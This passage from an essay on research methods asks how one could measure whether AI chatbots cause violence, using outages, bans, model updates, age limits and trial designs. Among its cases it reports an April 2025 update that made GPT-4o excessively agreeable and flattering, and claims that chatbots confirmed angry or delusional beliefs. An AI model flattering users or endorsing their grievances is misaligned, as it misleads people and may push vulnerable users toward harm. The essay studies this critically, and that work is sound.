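To apply the framework to violence, researchers would need to know, for example, how many adults tell a chatbot that they want to hurt someone, and how many of those adults commit an assault each year. Neither number is public. Mengesha and colleagues warn that their method is harder to apply to deliberate harms, because attackers do not make themselves known and failed attacks go unreported. They tried it on cyberattacks and deepfake scams and could not classify the trend in either.

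### Potential harm from public AI content

These collections mostly concern private conversations. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined public AI content, using 112 articles that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 46 of the items had substantive potential to contribute to harm and 66 had little or none. Social unrest and vigilante violence together formed one of eight fields of possible harm; others included financial scams and damage to health.

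Under their model, a claim's potential depends on whether it is seriously misleading, whether its subject matters, whether enough people believed it, and whether those people had the means and motivation to act. Of the 66 items with little potential, 24 had too few believers, 19 were about something inconsequential, 17 were only narrowly inaccurate, and 6 had believers who lacked the means or motivation to act.

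These questions follow some of the steps between a message and an attack, so fact-checkers can sensibly use the model to set priorities. But the model rates only potential harm, and a fake video could have every feature needed to start a riot and still lead to no violence. The 46 items also do not show that 41% of AI-generated falsehoods are dangerous, because Full Fact had already chosen these claims as worth checking.

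It was often unclear whether AI had been involved. The fact-checkers were unequivocal about this in only 33 of the 112 articles, and almost certain in another 13. Even if an item covered in the other 66 articles had led to violence, it would be weak evidence about AI.

### Testing models instead of people

Researchers can test the models instead of relying on reported cases. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the international response to the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, does this with its Elevate benchmark. The benchmark tests how AI models behave, but it doesn't measure what happens to the people who use them.

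In a test of this kind, unlike in a collection of lawsuits, the testers know how many prompts they used and can count good replies as well as bad ones. They can also repeat the test on a new model before anyone is harmed. However, halving a model's rate of bad replies might not halve the number of attacks. That depends on how often real users make such requests, whether they try again or switch to another model, and whether the replies affect what they do.

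Case counts can blur this distinction. Mengesha and colleagues searched another collection, the AI Incident Database, for harmful replies about suicide and self-harm, and found 12 matches for 2025. Three were reports of safety tests, which may not have involved a suicidal person. Those three entries are reasonable evidence about a model's replies, but including them in a count of injured people would make that count unreliable.

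### When national figures stay flat

National totals can hide a danger that dramatic cases can exaggerate. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, has used flat national trends to argue that chatbots are not driving people to suicide. The same argument applied to violence would be that if chatbots made people dangerous, crime should have risen as millions of people started using them.

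A homicide total that stays flat as chatbot use spreads is good evidence against a very large effect. In a country with 20,000 homicides a year where half of adults start using chatbots, doubling users' risk of killing someone would raise homicides to about 30,000, an increase that would be easy to notice. The total could stay flat only if some other change prevented about 10,000 killings at the same time.

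A small effect would be hard to detect in annual homicide totals. Suppose chatbots led to 100 additional homicides in one year, an increase of 0.5%. Even if the underlying risk never changed, chance alone would move the annual total by up to about 280 in either direction in 19 years out of 20. Homicide rates also depend on policing, the economy and the age of the population. If one of these reduced homicides by 1% in the same year, the total would fall by about 100 despite the deaths that chatbots had caused.

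## Outages, bans and updates as natural experiments on AI

When access to AI changes suddenly for reasons unrelated to violence, researchers can make a sharper comparison than annual crime figures allow. Such changes are common because services break down, regulators block them, and companies release models, withdraw them or exclude some users.

Researchers have used outages, bans and updates to estimate AI's effects on programming, share trading, petitions and emotional distress. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used one to estimate an effect on violence.

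### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban about four weeks later. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used the ban to study more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The paper used difference-in-differences to compare users in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain. The comparison covered only four working days before the ban and four after it began, because Easter followed.

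They found no significant effect on overall output, but less experienced users (those who had joined GitHub since 2017) became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban. ChatGPT may have been slowing these users down with its mistakes, or distracting them.

A longer study of the same ban reached almost the opposite conclusion. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They estimate that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, and that beginners had gained the most productivity from using it. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%.

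Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to judge, because programmers work in cycles of design, coding and testing. The two studies also used different comparison countries and different measures of output, so the length of the window may not explain the whole disagreement. A longer window also gives Italy and its neighbours more time to diverge for other reasons. Researchers studying violence would face the same choice between a short and a long window, with far fewer events to analyse.

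### Outages and share trading

Unlike Italy's ban, outages happen repeatedly and at irregular times. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that US share trading volume fell when ChatGPT was down. They studied eight major outages, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, during trading hours between February and August 2023. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university, puts the fall at roughly 10% of average volume.

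Trading began to fall only about 30 minutes into an outage. The delay suggests that investors used ChatGPT to interpret information, because trading should have dropped at once if they had been using it to place orders. The fall was also larger for companies that had released news that day, which is consistent with this explanation.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024. For each share, it compared every five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Trading by private investors was 5.6% lower during outages. The study could detect such a small change over a few hours because it had 1.56 million observations of 2,340 shares. But those observations come from only 21 outages, and anything else that happened during one of them could have affected thousands of shares at once.

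An outage can show that some people were relying on a chatbot without showing which people. Studies of outages differ on which investors rely on ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues found larger falls among professional investors than among private ones. But WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research in which private investors' trades normally matched the views that AI tools drew from the news, but not during outages.

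Outages can also postpone activity. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, covers well over a hundred disruptions lasting one to 24 hours. People who trade cryptocurrency with automated programs released fewer new programs in the first days after a disruption began, and releases rebounded on the third day. Even with the rebound, total releases from the day of the outage through the third day after it were about 15% lower. A study of violence would need a similar follow-up to distinguish attacks that an outage prevented from those it delayed.

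### A writing tool for petitions

The studies of Italy and of share trading examine people's own use of a chatbot. The closest natural experiment on public AI content comes from Change.org, a website where anyone can publish a petition. The site introduced an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access from 2 October 2023, and users in Australia got it eleven weeks later.

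Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used this delay for a difference-in-differences analysis in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. They estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions in the three countries during those weeks. The tool lengthened the median petition from 110 words to about 164 and made petitions more similar to one another. Independent raters judged petitions created after the tool arrived to be better written and more persuasive.

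The petitions did not attract more support. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. The main analysis used only Australia for comparison, but the results were similar when the researchers added India and New Zealand.

Corpus and colleagues suggest that the AI drafts may have lacked specific local detail, that readers may have suspected AI wrote them, or that people may have made less effort to promote a petition they had not written. Petitions also compete for readers' attention, so if most become more persuasive at once, none may gain an advantage.

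In the experiments on petition signing, a chatbot talked to each person about one petition, so petitions did not compete with each other. The two kinds of study therefore don't conflict. Still, the Change.org result is a reason not to judge the danger of AI-generated propaganda by how persuasive raters find it. If hateful posts already compete for the same readers, better-written ones might replace others without causing more attacks.

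### When a company changes an AI companion

Some people treat a chatbot as a friend or partner, and companies sometimes change or remove these chatbots without the users' agreement. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such disruptions between February 2023 and May 2026, including the removal of erotic role-play from the companion app Replika.

The researchers had enough data to analyse 19 of the disruptions. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from the relevant Reddit forums, from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after, and used software to classify each one for signs of distress. They then compared distress after each disruption with the level expected from the earlier trend, using unrelated forums, such as one about films, to account for wider changes in mood.

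After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress by about 6%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 11%, but the margin of error includes zero. The increase in suicidal expression was larger when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, such as a particular model.

Do and colleagues usually included a disruption only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly, which makes the average reaction look worse. Upset users may also have posted more than usual, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if the disruption had made nobody more distressed. The study did not measure violence.

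Even so, disruptions have an advantage over studies in which people choose when to start, because the date on which a company removes a feature does not depend on events in any one user's life. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, compared 3,451 Replika users with similar Reddit users over the year before and the year after the Replika users first posted in a Replika forum. The Replika users began to write more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. But a divorce, for example, could lead someone both to download Replika and to write about loneliness.

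### Changing the model but not the access

A new model changes what a chatbot writes, much as German radio changed in 1933, when the same stations began to carry Nazi broadcasts. People continue to spend time with the chatbot and can still use it for work, so a change in violence is easier to attribute to the replies than it would be after an outage or a ban.

Release dates are easy to misuse, though. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examines claims that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 led people to ask fewer questions online. The study repeated its analysis for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, and found apparent effects as large as the published ones. In one comparison, the supposedly affected communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year relative to the others.

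The existing study closest to violence, *Unintentional Consequences* (2025), reports that the weekly number of internet addresses reported for malicious activity rose immediately after ChatGPT's release. The analysis compared later reports with a projection of the earlier trend, so any other change at about that time could have produced the same result. An immediate rise is also a little suspicious, since criminals would have needed time to learn how to use the tool. If ChatGPT did increase cybercrime, it probably did so by giving practical help, so the finding would be weak evidence about whether it persuades people to hurt anyone.

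Repeated releases provide stronger evidence than a single one. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) examines a series of price cuts and new models. Reviews changed after several of them, including new models in May, July and September 2024, with no significant signs of divergence beforehand. Coincidence could explain one of these changes but is less likely to explain all of them.

It is also hard to know what effect a new model had. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 Reddit posts and found that posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT began to rise soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. The rise was gradual, and the paper does not claim to show that GPT-4o caused it.

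In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, and many users complained that the newer models lacked empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested GPT-4o and two later models with the same scripted conversations. An automated scoring tool gave all three similar marks for empathy. The smallest of the GPT-5 models scored higher than GPT-4o for recognising a crisis (9.2 out of 10 against 8.4) but slightly lower for avoiding unsafe advice. If violence had changed after the switch, researchers could not have told which of these differences was responsible. OpenAI also temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, so some people were without it for much less time than others.

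A shorter episode is more relevant to the claims about the Greenwich killing. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable and flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Until then, millions of people used a chatbot that was more likely to agree with them, for reasons unrelated to anything they had done. If confirming angry or delusional beliefs leads quickly to violence, violence should have increased during those days, though an effect that takes weeks to build would not have appeared.

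### Four tests for a study of violence

To use any of these shocks to study violence, researchers would have to show that it reduced people's use of AI or changed the replies they received, that it lasted long enough to affect violence, and that it could not affect violence in another way. They would also need to know which people it affected. The table applies these tests to the four main kinds of shock.

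| Shock | Did use fall? | Other routes to violence | Time for an effect to appear | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Partly, because users can switch to a rival | Lost work, frustration, free time | Minutes or hours | People who wanted to use the service at that time |
| National ban | Partly, because of VPNs and rivals | Lost work, free time | Weeks | Users who do not get round the ban |
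| Model release or withdrawal | Often not, but the replies change | Distress at losing a familiar model | Days to months | Users of that model, especially those attached to it |
| Age limit | Depends on age checks and rivals | Distress, free time, other rules based on age | Months | Minors who used the service and cannot evade the limit |

In Italy, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, jumped after the ban, as did the use of Tor, a network that does the same. The rival chatbots Claude and Bard also remained available. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound, while Bonabi and colleagues conclude that VPNs and rival chatbots made little difference to their own estimates.

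The average fall in use could be misleading in a study of violence, because the users who matter most may reduce their use least. Someone who spends every night discussing a grudge with a chatbot has more reason to find a way round a ban than someone who uses it for recipes. After OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, she opened another.

Simultaneous outages make it harder for users to switch to another chatbot. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at overlapping times, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) describes as unusual. But *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the first ChatGPT fault after about 34 minutes, and that the faults affected only some users. So even these overlapping outages would have prevented relatively few conversations.

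Researchers can sometimes measure changes in AI use directly. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses households' browsing records from February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search function to people without an account. Similar records could show how much people used a chatbot during an outage and whether they switched to another one.

An outage can also affect violence for reasons unrelated to what people read. An office worker who cannot finish a report may come home angry, and a teenager who cannot chat to a companion may go out instead. In the second case, the outage removes the kind of incapacitation that kept cinema audiences away from bars. A rise in assaults during an outage could therefore mean that chatbots had been calming people down, or only that they had been keeping them at home.

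Some outages have causes that also affect other services. Cheng and colleagues checked news reports for other failures at the same times, and *AIDA* accounts for problems at the cloud companies that host many websites. A study of violence could also compare outages of AI coding tools with outages of general chatbots. Both disrupt work, but only chatbot outages would interrupt many personal conversations.

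The main problem with outages is that they may be too short, so researchers can use them to measure only fast effects, such as a chatbot encouraging an angry man to go to his neighbour's house that night. Traders reacted to the loss of ChatGPT within half an hour because the news they were interpreting quickly went out of date. A delusion that has grown over months of conversation will not disappear because the chatbot is unavailable for an evening.

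To find slower effects, researchers need lasting differences in use, like those that Twitter's promotion at South by Southwest created. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses households' browsing habits in 2021 to predict which of them would start using ChatGPT after its release. A study of violence could use average browsing habits in each county in the same way. But young people and students probably browse differently from others, and violence among them may follow a different trend. Browsing habits would then be related to violence for reasons other than ChatGPT use, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

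### Character.AI and the age of 18

In October 2025, the companion service Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November. It first limited these chats to two hours a day. The company was under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user.

The rule seems to allow a simple comparison between people just under and just over the age cutoff of 18. Someone aged 17 years and 11 months lost access, while someone two months older kept it, and the two should otherwise be much alike. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design.

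However, a lot changes at 18 besides access to Character.AI. Many Americans leave school and move away from home at about that age. At 18, federal law allows them to buy a rifle from a licensed dealer, and most states start trying them as adults. Any of these could make violence, or the number of arrests, change suddenly at 18 even if Character.AI had no effect.

Researchers could deal with much of this problem by comparing the gap between the two ages before and after the age limit. Suppose that before it, police made 500 arrests for assault per 100,000 people aged 17 and 560 per 100,000 aged 18. After it, the figures are 480 and 560. The gap has grown from 60 to 80, so researchers would attribute 20 fewer arrests per 100,000 to the age limit. They would have to assume that leaving school, gun laws and everything else that changes at 18 would have produced the same gap in both periods.

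That assumption could fail if other limits on teenagers began at about the same time. Meta, for example, has also restricted minors' use of its AI, and the estimate would include the effect of any such rule that began in the same period. Teenagers can also lie about their age, borrow an older friend's account or use another chatbot. Those who lose a companion may become distressed, which could itself affect their behavior.

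A user who is a month short of 18 loses access for only a month, so comparing people just under 18 with people just over 18 mainly measures the effect of a short interruption. Including 16-year-olds and 19-year-olds would capture longer losses of access, but people at those ages differ more in other ways.

State laws may eventually allow a better comparison. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts 16 chatbot laws signed in American states that year and cites a survey in which 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots. If some states limit minors' access and others do not, researchers can compare 17-year-olds across states. They would need to check that states did not pass their laws in response to local violence and that companies enforced the limits.

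### How many outages a study would need

Even a perfect shock is of little use if it covers too few violent events. Homicides are relatively well recorded, but they are rare. If they happen independently at a known average rate, the number in any period varies by chance by about the square root of the number expected, N. For an 80% chance of detecting a proportional change d at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the change has to be about 2.8 times as large as that chance variation:

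d × N ≥ 2.8 × √N, so N ≥ (2.8 / d)²

For a 1% change, d is 0.01 and the study needs 78,400 expected homicides. If a country has 40 homicides a day, a ten-hour outage covers about 17, so the study needs about 4,700 such outages. For a 10% change, it needs 784 expected homicides, or about 47 outages.

Real outages are usually shorter. The eight that Cheng and colleagues studied lasted about 16 hours in total, and about 27 homicides would occur in that time at this rate. Researchers could detect an effect on homicide only if it changed that number by more than half. A four-week ban in a country with one homicide a day would cover 28 homicides, so the effect would have to be about as large. If the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o was in use for four days, that period covered about 160 homicides in a country with 40 a day, enough to detect a change of about 22%.

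These figures are optimistic because they assume that researchers know the normal homicide rate exactly, that homicides vary no more than expected by chance, and that all AI use stops during an outage. The table shows how many ten-hour outages a study would need to detect a 1% change under less favourable assumptions.

| Assumption | Outages needed |
|---|---|
| All three ideal assumptions hold | 4,700 |
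| Researchers estimate the normal rate from the same hours on five other days | 5,600 |
| The variance of homicide counts is 1.5 times what chance would predict | 7,100 |
| Only half of AI use stops | 18,800 |
| All three problems occur together | 33,900 |

The normal rate has to be estimated, and any error in the estimate adds to the uncertainty. Homicides also vary more than chance predicts, because they rise in hot weather and at weekends, and because one attack can have several victims. Incomplete loss of access is the biggest problem. If half of AI use continues, a 1% effect shrinks to 0.5%, which takes four times as many events to detect.

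A 1% change in all homicides would also be a large effect for chatbots. If chatbot users commit half of all homicides, an outage would have to change their risk of killing someone by 2% to change the total by 1%. Most of them would not have been using a chatbot during those ten hours.

Assaults are much more common than homicides. If police record 2,000 a day, a ten-hour outage covers about 830, and 94 outages would be enough to detect a 1% change under the ideal assumptions. Dahl and DellaVigna could detect changes of about that size because they had ten years of weekends. But most assaults probably have nothing to do with AI. If chatbots caused five additional attacks a day, those would equal 12.5% of 40 daily homicides but only 0.25% of 2,000 daily assaults, and detecting a change that small would take about 1,500 outages.

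Combining records from several countries would reduce the number of outages needed, since a worldwide outage affects all of them at once. With ten countries that each had 40 homicides a day, the number needed to detect a 1% change would fall from 4,700 to 470. Researchers would need to know the hour of each homicide, and they would still have to rule out the effects of anything else that happened in all ten countries during an outage.

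## When every user receives a different message

Some methods built for radio and social media do not work for chatbots because a chatbot's replies differ from user to user. Data from more outages would make an estimate more precise, but could not show which conversations contributed to violence.

### Which assumptions survive

Studies of older media relied, to varying degrees, on five conditions. The table shows how well each one holds for radio, social media and the two kinds of AI material.

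| Condition | Radio | Social media | Public AI content | Private AI conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common message | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Exposure that outsiders can map | Mostly | Partly | Partly, if they can recognise it | No |
| Stable treatment | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Few spillovers | No | No | No | Probably |
| Known audience | Partly | To the platform | To the platform | To the company, as accounts |

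When everyone receives the same message, researchers know what the exposed group heard or read. Social media users see different selections of posts, but each post is the same for everyone who sees it. AI makes it easy to write a separate version for every reader, though outsiders can still collect and compare the versions. In private conversations with AI, every user may read a different text.

Outside researchers could use terrain to predict who could hear a radio station. Tracking who sees a social media post has always been harder, and it is becoming more difficult. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed its CrowdTangle research tool in 2024. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), the data platforms still supply differ from what ordinary users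 see. Private conversations leave no public trace unless the user shares them.

A treatment is stable if exposure means the same thing throughout a study. Radio stations can change their politics, but historians can usually date the change. Platforms adjust how they rank posts, which affects both human and AI-made posts. Chatbots are even less stable, because companies update the models, some chatbots draw on a user's earlier conversations, and the same question can produce a different answer a minute later.

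Spillovers are less of a problem in studies of private conversations. RTLM affected villages that could not receive its broadcasts, and a public post can help several attackers find one another, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A chatbot's reply goes to one user. Assigning individual users at random is therefore a better test for a chatbot than for a social media feed, although a user may still show the reply to friends or recruit them.

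Radio researchers used surveys and subscription figures to estimate who was listening. Social media companies know which accounts saw a post, and chatbot companies know which accounts took part in a conversation. But families share accounts, and one person can open several accounts or use a rival service.

### Separating AI authorship from the claim

Most methods for studying social media also work for public AI content. A Facebook outage hides AI-made posts along with all the others, and a law on hateful posts can remove those made by AI as well as those written by people. The added difficulty is working out how much of any effect is due to AI.

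Suppose an AI-made video falsely shows a refugee attacking a child, and the towns where it spreads have 12 more attacks than they would have had without it. If an ordinary text post making the same claim would have led to 9 more attacks, the AI video accounts for only 3 of the 12. But if nobody would have made the claim without an AI tool, the tool accounts for all 12. The effect of using AI to present a given claim and the effect of having AI available are different estimands. A platform needs an estimate of the first to decide whether to label AI videos, and a government needs an estimate of the second to decide whether to restrict the tools.

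Experiments can isolate the effect of presentation by holding the claim fixed. Researchers could show one group a human-written version of a claim and another group an AI-written version, then tell a random half of each group that AI wrote it. This would separate the effect of the text from the effect of believing that AI wrote it. For ethical reasons the claims would have to be harmless, so the results might not apply to a rumour about an attack on a child.

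Outside an experiment, researchers first have to recognise AI content. Lai and colleagues describe three approaches: looking for visible flaws, running detection software, and checking for watermarks or other records of origin. Visible flaws become rarer as generative tools improve, and people can fake or remove watermarks.

Detection errors make AI's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose AI wrote 20% of posts, and a detector catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of human posts. About 67% of the flagged posts are then AI-written, compared with about 5% of the rest. If the errors are random, comparing flagged and unflagged posts recovers only about 61% of the true difference between AI and human posts. The errors probably aren't random, because the most convincing AI posts are also the hardest to detect.

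### Random assignment to a chatbot

For private conversations, researchers also need to decide what they are treating as the cause. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, separate four things that people often run together:

- Z, the assignment, is the condition that researchers give a person, such as a civil or an uncivil chatbot.
- π, the policy, is the set of rules that governs the chatbot's replies, including its hidden instructions and its training.
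- H, the history, is everything that the two sides have written so far.
- C, the realized conversation, is the full exchange that results.

If A stands for the chatbot's messages and R for the user's, a conversation in which the chatbot speaks first is

C = (A₀, R₁, A₁, R₂, …, A_T)

At each turn t, the policy turns the history into a reply, often with some randomness:

A_t ~ π_t(H_t)

The researchers control Z and can choose π, but the user writes every R, and each R becomes part of the history that shapes the next reply.

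Fresh and Shin illustrate the problem with an invented study of whether uncivil conversations change people's views of democratic institutions. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned an uncivil chatbot, which opens each conversation in the same way. The therapist soon steers the exchange towards civility, while the troll replies with an insult and the conversation gets nastier. Z and π are the same for both people, but H and C are very different because of traits that probably also affect what the two think of democracy.

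Random assignment still gives a valid estimate of one thing. If Y is the outcome, z is the uncivil condition and z′ is the civil one, the effect of assignment is

τ_Z = E[Y(z) − Y(z′)]

where E means the average over all participants. Therapists and trolls are equally likely to end up in either group, so the difference between the groups' average outcomes estimates τ_Z. This is an intent-to-treat effect, and it includes whatever conversations the assignment led to.

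Comparing the people a chatbot insulted with those it did not insult does not measure the effect of the insults. Suppose 500 calm and 500 hostile people all use an uncivil chatbot, which insults 50 of the calm people and 400 of the hostile ones. Afterwards, the calm people average 20 on a 100-point scale of hostility and the hostile people average 60, whether or not the chatbot insulted them, so the insults had no effect. Yet the people it insulted average 56 and the others average 27, because most of the people it insulted were already hostile. Anyone who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that insults raise hostility by almost 30 points.

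Researchers could try to avoid this by comparing people whose conversations were identical up to the insult. But long conversations almost never repeat word for word, so there is usually nobody to compare. The same reply can also mean different things depending on what came before it. In Fresh and Shin's example, "I understand your concern about democratic institutions" is reassuring after a respectful exchange and patronising after a string of dismissive replies. An insulting reply may also be longer or more emotional than a polite one, so any of these features could explain a difference in outcomes. Fresh and Shin call this mixing of features bundling, and it would remain a problem even if researchers assigned each message at random.

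One suggested method is to randomize within the conversation, for example by choosing at random between two replies when a user reaches a certain point. This estimates the effect of one reply compared with the other, but only for conversations that reach that point.

A company might be able to learn something similar from past conversations. A model's reply depends on its input and on chance. If the company has kept the model and the complete input, it can run the model many times from the same point and count how often it endorses a user's grievance. Researchers could then compare users who had the same probability of receiving an endorsement, such as 30%, but happened to receive different replies. A complete record of the input also removes much of the problem that makes Fresh and Shin more pessimistic about past conversations. They argue that the recorded history may omit traits that affect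 both the reply and the outcome, but a user's traits can affect the model's reply only through its input. Bundling would still be a problem with this method.

### Regulating a system and blaming it for an attack

Suppose a company randomly assigns 10 million users to its current chatbot and 10 million to a version with stronger safeguards. Over the next year, 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second commit serious attacks. The best estimate is that the safeguards prevent 20 attacks a year for every 10 million users.

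A regulator deciding whether to require the safeguards could act on this result without knowing which replies made the difference, because the trial compared the systems the regulator is choosing between. The regulator could also check whether the safeguards helped some people and harmed others, as long as it grouped users by something recorded before they were assigned to a system, such as age. Grouping them by how angry their later conversations became would bring back the problem of the therapist and the troll.

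A court considering one of the 50 attackers would need to know whether his attack would have happened under the safer version. If the safeguards never cause an attack, about 20 of the 50 attacks would not have happened. But the experiment cannot show whether his was one of them, so the court would have to rely on his logs and other evidence about him.

### Designs for private conversations

Several designs could estimate how chatbots affect violence without assigning anyone a more dangerous one.

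| Design | Estimand | Data | Main assumptions | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized safety change | Effect of assignment to the safer system | List of assignments and crime records | Accurate matching of accounts to records | Too few crimes, or users switch to rivals |
| Staggered safety change | Effect of an area getting the change earlier | Start dates and police totals by area | Similar trends without the change | Company starts where it is most worried |
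| Case-control study | Ratio of the odds of attacking with and without a type of reply | Logs of offenders and similar users | Matching accounts for earlier risk | Logs omit important differences |
| Encouragement design | Effect on people who use a feature because of an offer | Offers, use and crime records | Offer affects violence only through use | Few high-risk users accept |
| Target-trial emulation | Effect of a pattern of AI use | Repeated surveys or logs, with outcomes | All relevant differences measured | Hidden differences and dropout |

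A company could run the randomized trial most easily, since it already controls which system each account uses. The main obstacle is again the small number of violent events. Because the counts in both groups vary by chance, each group needs twice as many events as the earlier power formula gives. Detecting a 1% fall in assaults would take about 157,000 arrests per group. If police arrest 0.4% of users for assault each year, a one-year trial would need about 39 million users per group. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function. The largest companies might therefore have enough users, but hardly anyone else would.

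A trial limited to high-risk users could be far smaller. Suppose the company randomizes users when its software first flags a message about hurting someone. If 2% of these users would be arrested for assault within a year and the safeguards prevent a tenth of those arrests, about 78,000 users per group would be enough. The flag has to come before the assignment because safeguards already running in one group might change what its users typed, and the flagged users in the two groups would no longer be alike.

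Stricter replies may also lead users to switch to another chatbot. The trial would then correctly estimate the effect of one company tightening its rules while its rivals did not. A law that applied to every company might prevent more attacks because users would have fewer alternatives.

Researchers can avoid matching individual accounts to crime records if the company introduces the safeguards in different areas on different dates. They then compare police totals across the areas using difference-in-differences. The comparison is much more reliable if the company chooses the order by lottery than if it starts with the areas where it expects trouble. However, totals for a whole area include many people who don't use the chatbot, which dilutes any effect. Travel between areas also weakens the comparison, because users take their accounts with them.

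### Comparing offenders with similar users

A case-control study starts with the attacks and works backwards, so it needs far fewer people than a trial. Researchers take everyone in a region convicted of a certain crime, find comparable users who have not committed it, and compare what the chatbot wrote to each group beforehand. Choosing cases from court records avoids relying on those that became known because of a disturbing chat history.

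Suppose researchers obtain the logs of 200 offenders and 800 other users. The chatbot had endorsed a grievance against a particular person in 60 of the offenders' logs and 80 of the others'. The odds ratio is

(60 ÷ 140) ÷ (80 ÷ 720) = 3.9

For a rare crime, this would suggest that people whose grievances the chatbot endorsed were almost four times as likely to attack someone.

But a chatbot usually endorses a grievance only after the user has brought one up. Suppose 100 of the offenders and 140 of the other users had brought up a grievance. Among these people, the ratio is (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (80 ÷ 60), or 1.1. Most of the apparent danger arose because offenders were more likely to have a grievance.

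Matching can also remove a real effect. If the chatbot turned a vague complaint into a fixed grievance, comparing only people with fixed grievances leaves out that part of its influence. Researchers should match people on what they wrote before the first reply of the kind being studied. They would also need equally complete logs for both groups. Police may recover an offender's chats from several apps, while a comparison user's logs may come from only one company.

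This design could reveal a benefit, which a collection of lawsuits could not. If users who attacked someone were matched on anger with users who never did, and replies urging calm were more common among those who never attacked anyone, the odds ratio for those replies would be below 1.

### Offers and imitation trials

In an encouragement design, researchers offer something to randomly chosen people, who are free to refuse it. A company might offer half of its high-risk users a mode that slows down heated conversations and suggests a break. Suppose 30% of those who receive the offer use the mode, compared with 5% of the others, who find it on their own. In the group with the offer, 1.9% of people are arrested for assault, compared with 2.0% in the other group. Dividing the 0.1-point difference in arrests by the 25-point difference in use gives a reduction of 0.4 percentage points among people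 who used the mode because of the offer.

This calculation uses the offer as an instrument, so it fails if the offer affects people other than by getting them to use the mode. A message suggesting that someone needs to calm down might annoy him, even if he never opens the mode. If the offer changes the behaviour of only a quarter of people, the study also needs about 16 times as many participants as one in which everybody complies. The angriest users may be the least likely to accept the offer, in which case the estimate would mostly apply to other users.

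The same method can estimate the effect of a feature of the conversation, such as incivility, by using assignment to an uncivil chatbot as the instrument. Fresh and Shin warn that the assumptions are hard to meet. The assigned chatbot may also change the length of the conversation, and incivility may attract some people and repel others.

Target-trial emulation requires no random assignment. Researchers describe the trial they would like to run, including who could join, which groups to compare and when follow-up starts. They then find people in existing data who fit those rules and adjust for differences between the groups. Deciding in advance when follow-up starts prevents some mistakes, such as including only people who used a chatbot for six months, which would miss anyone who went to prison in the second month.

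*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used this method with a survey of US adults between June 2024 and January 2025. Of the 19,099 people in the first round, 15% used generative AI at least several times a week, and 3,109 answered again later. On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, the estimated effect of frequent use was −0.18 points, with a margin of error from −0.94 to 0.59. The study found no significant difference in the effect between groups, but could not rule out harm to vulnerable users.

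The margin of error makes a large average increase in depression unlikely, but this is weak evidence about violence because an average can hide large changes in a few people. If frequent use made one person in 1,000 worse by 10 points, the average would rise by only 0.01. About 84% of participants did not return for the follow-up, and people in crisis may have been especially likely to drop out. If frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, the follow-up included about 470 of them. At the assault rate used above, police would arrest about two of them for assault in a year.

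Researchers could use company logs to study many more people, but no choice of starting date would remove differences between people that nobody recorded, such as whether someone had recently lost a job.

### What researchers can obtain

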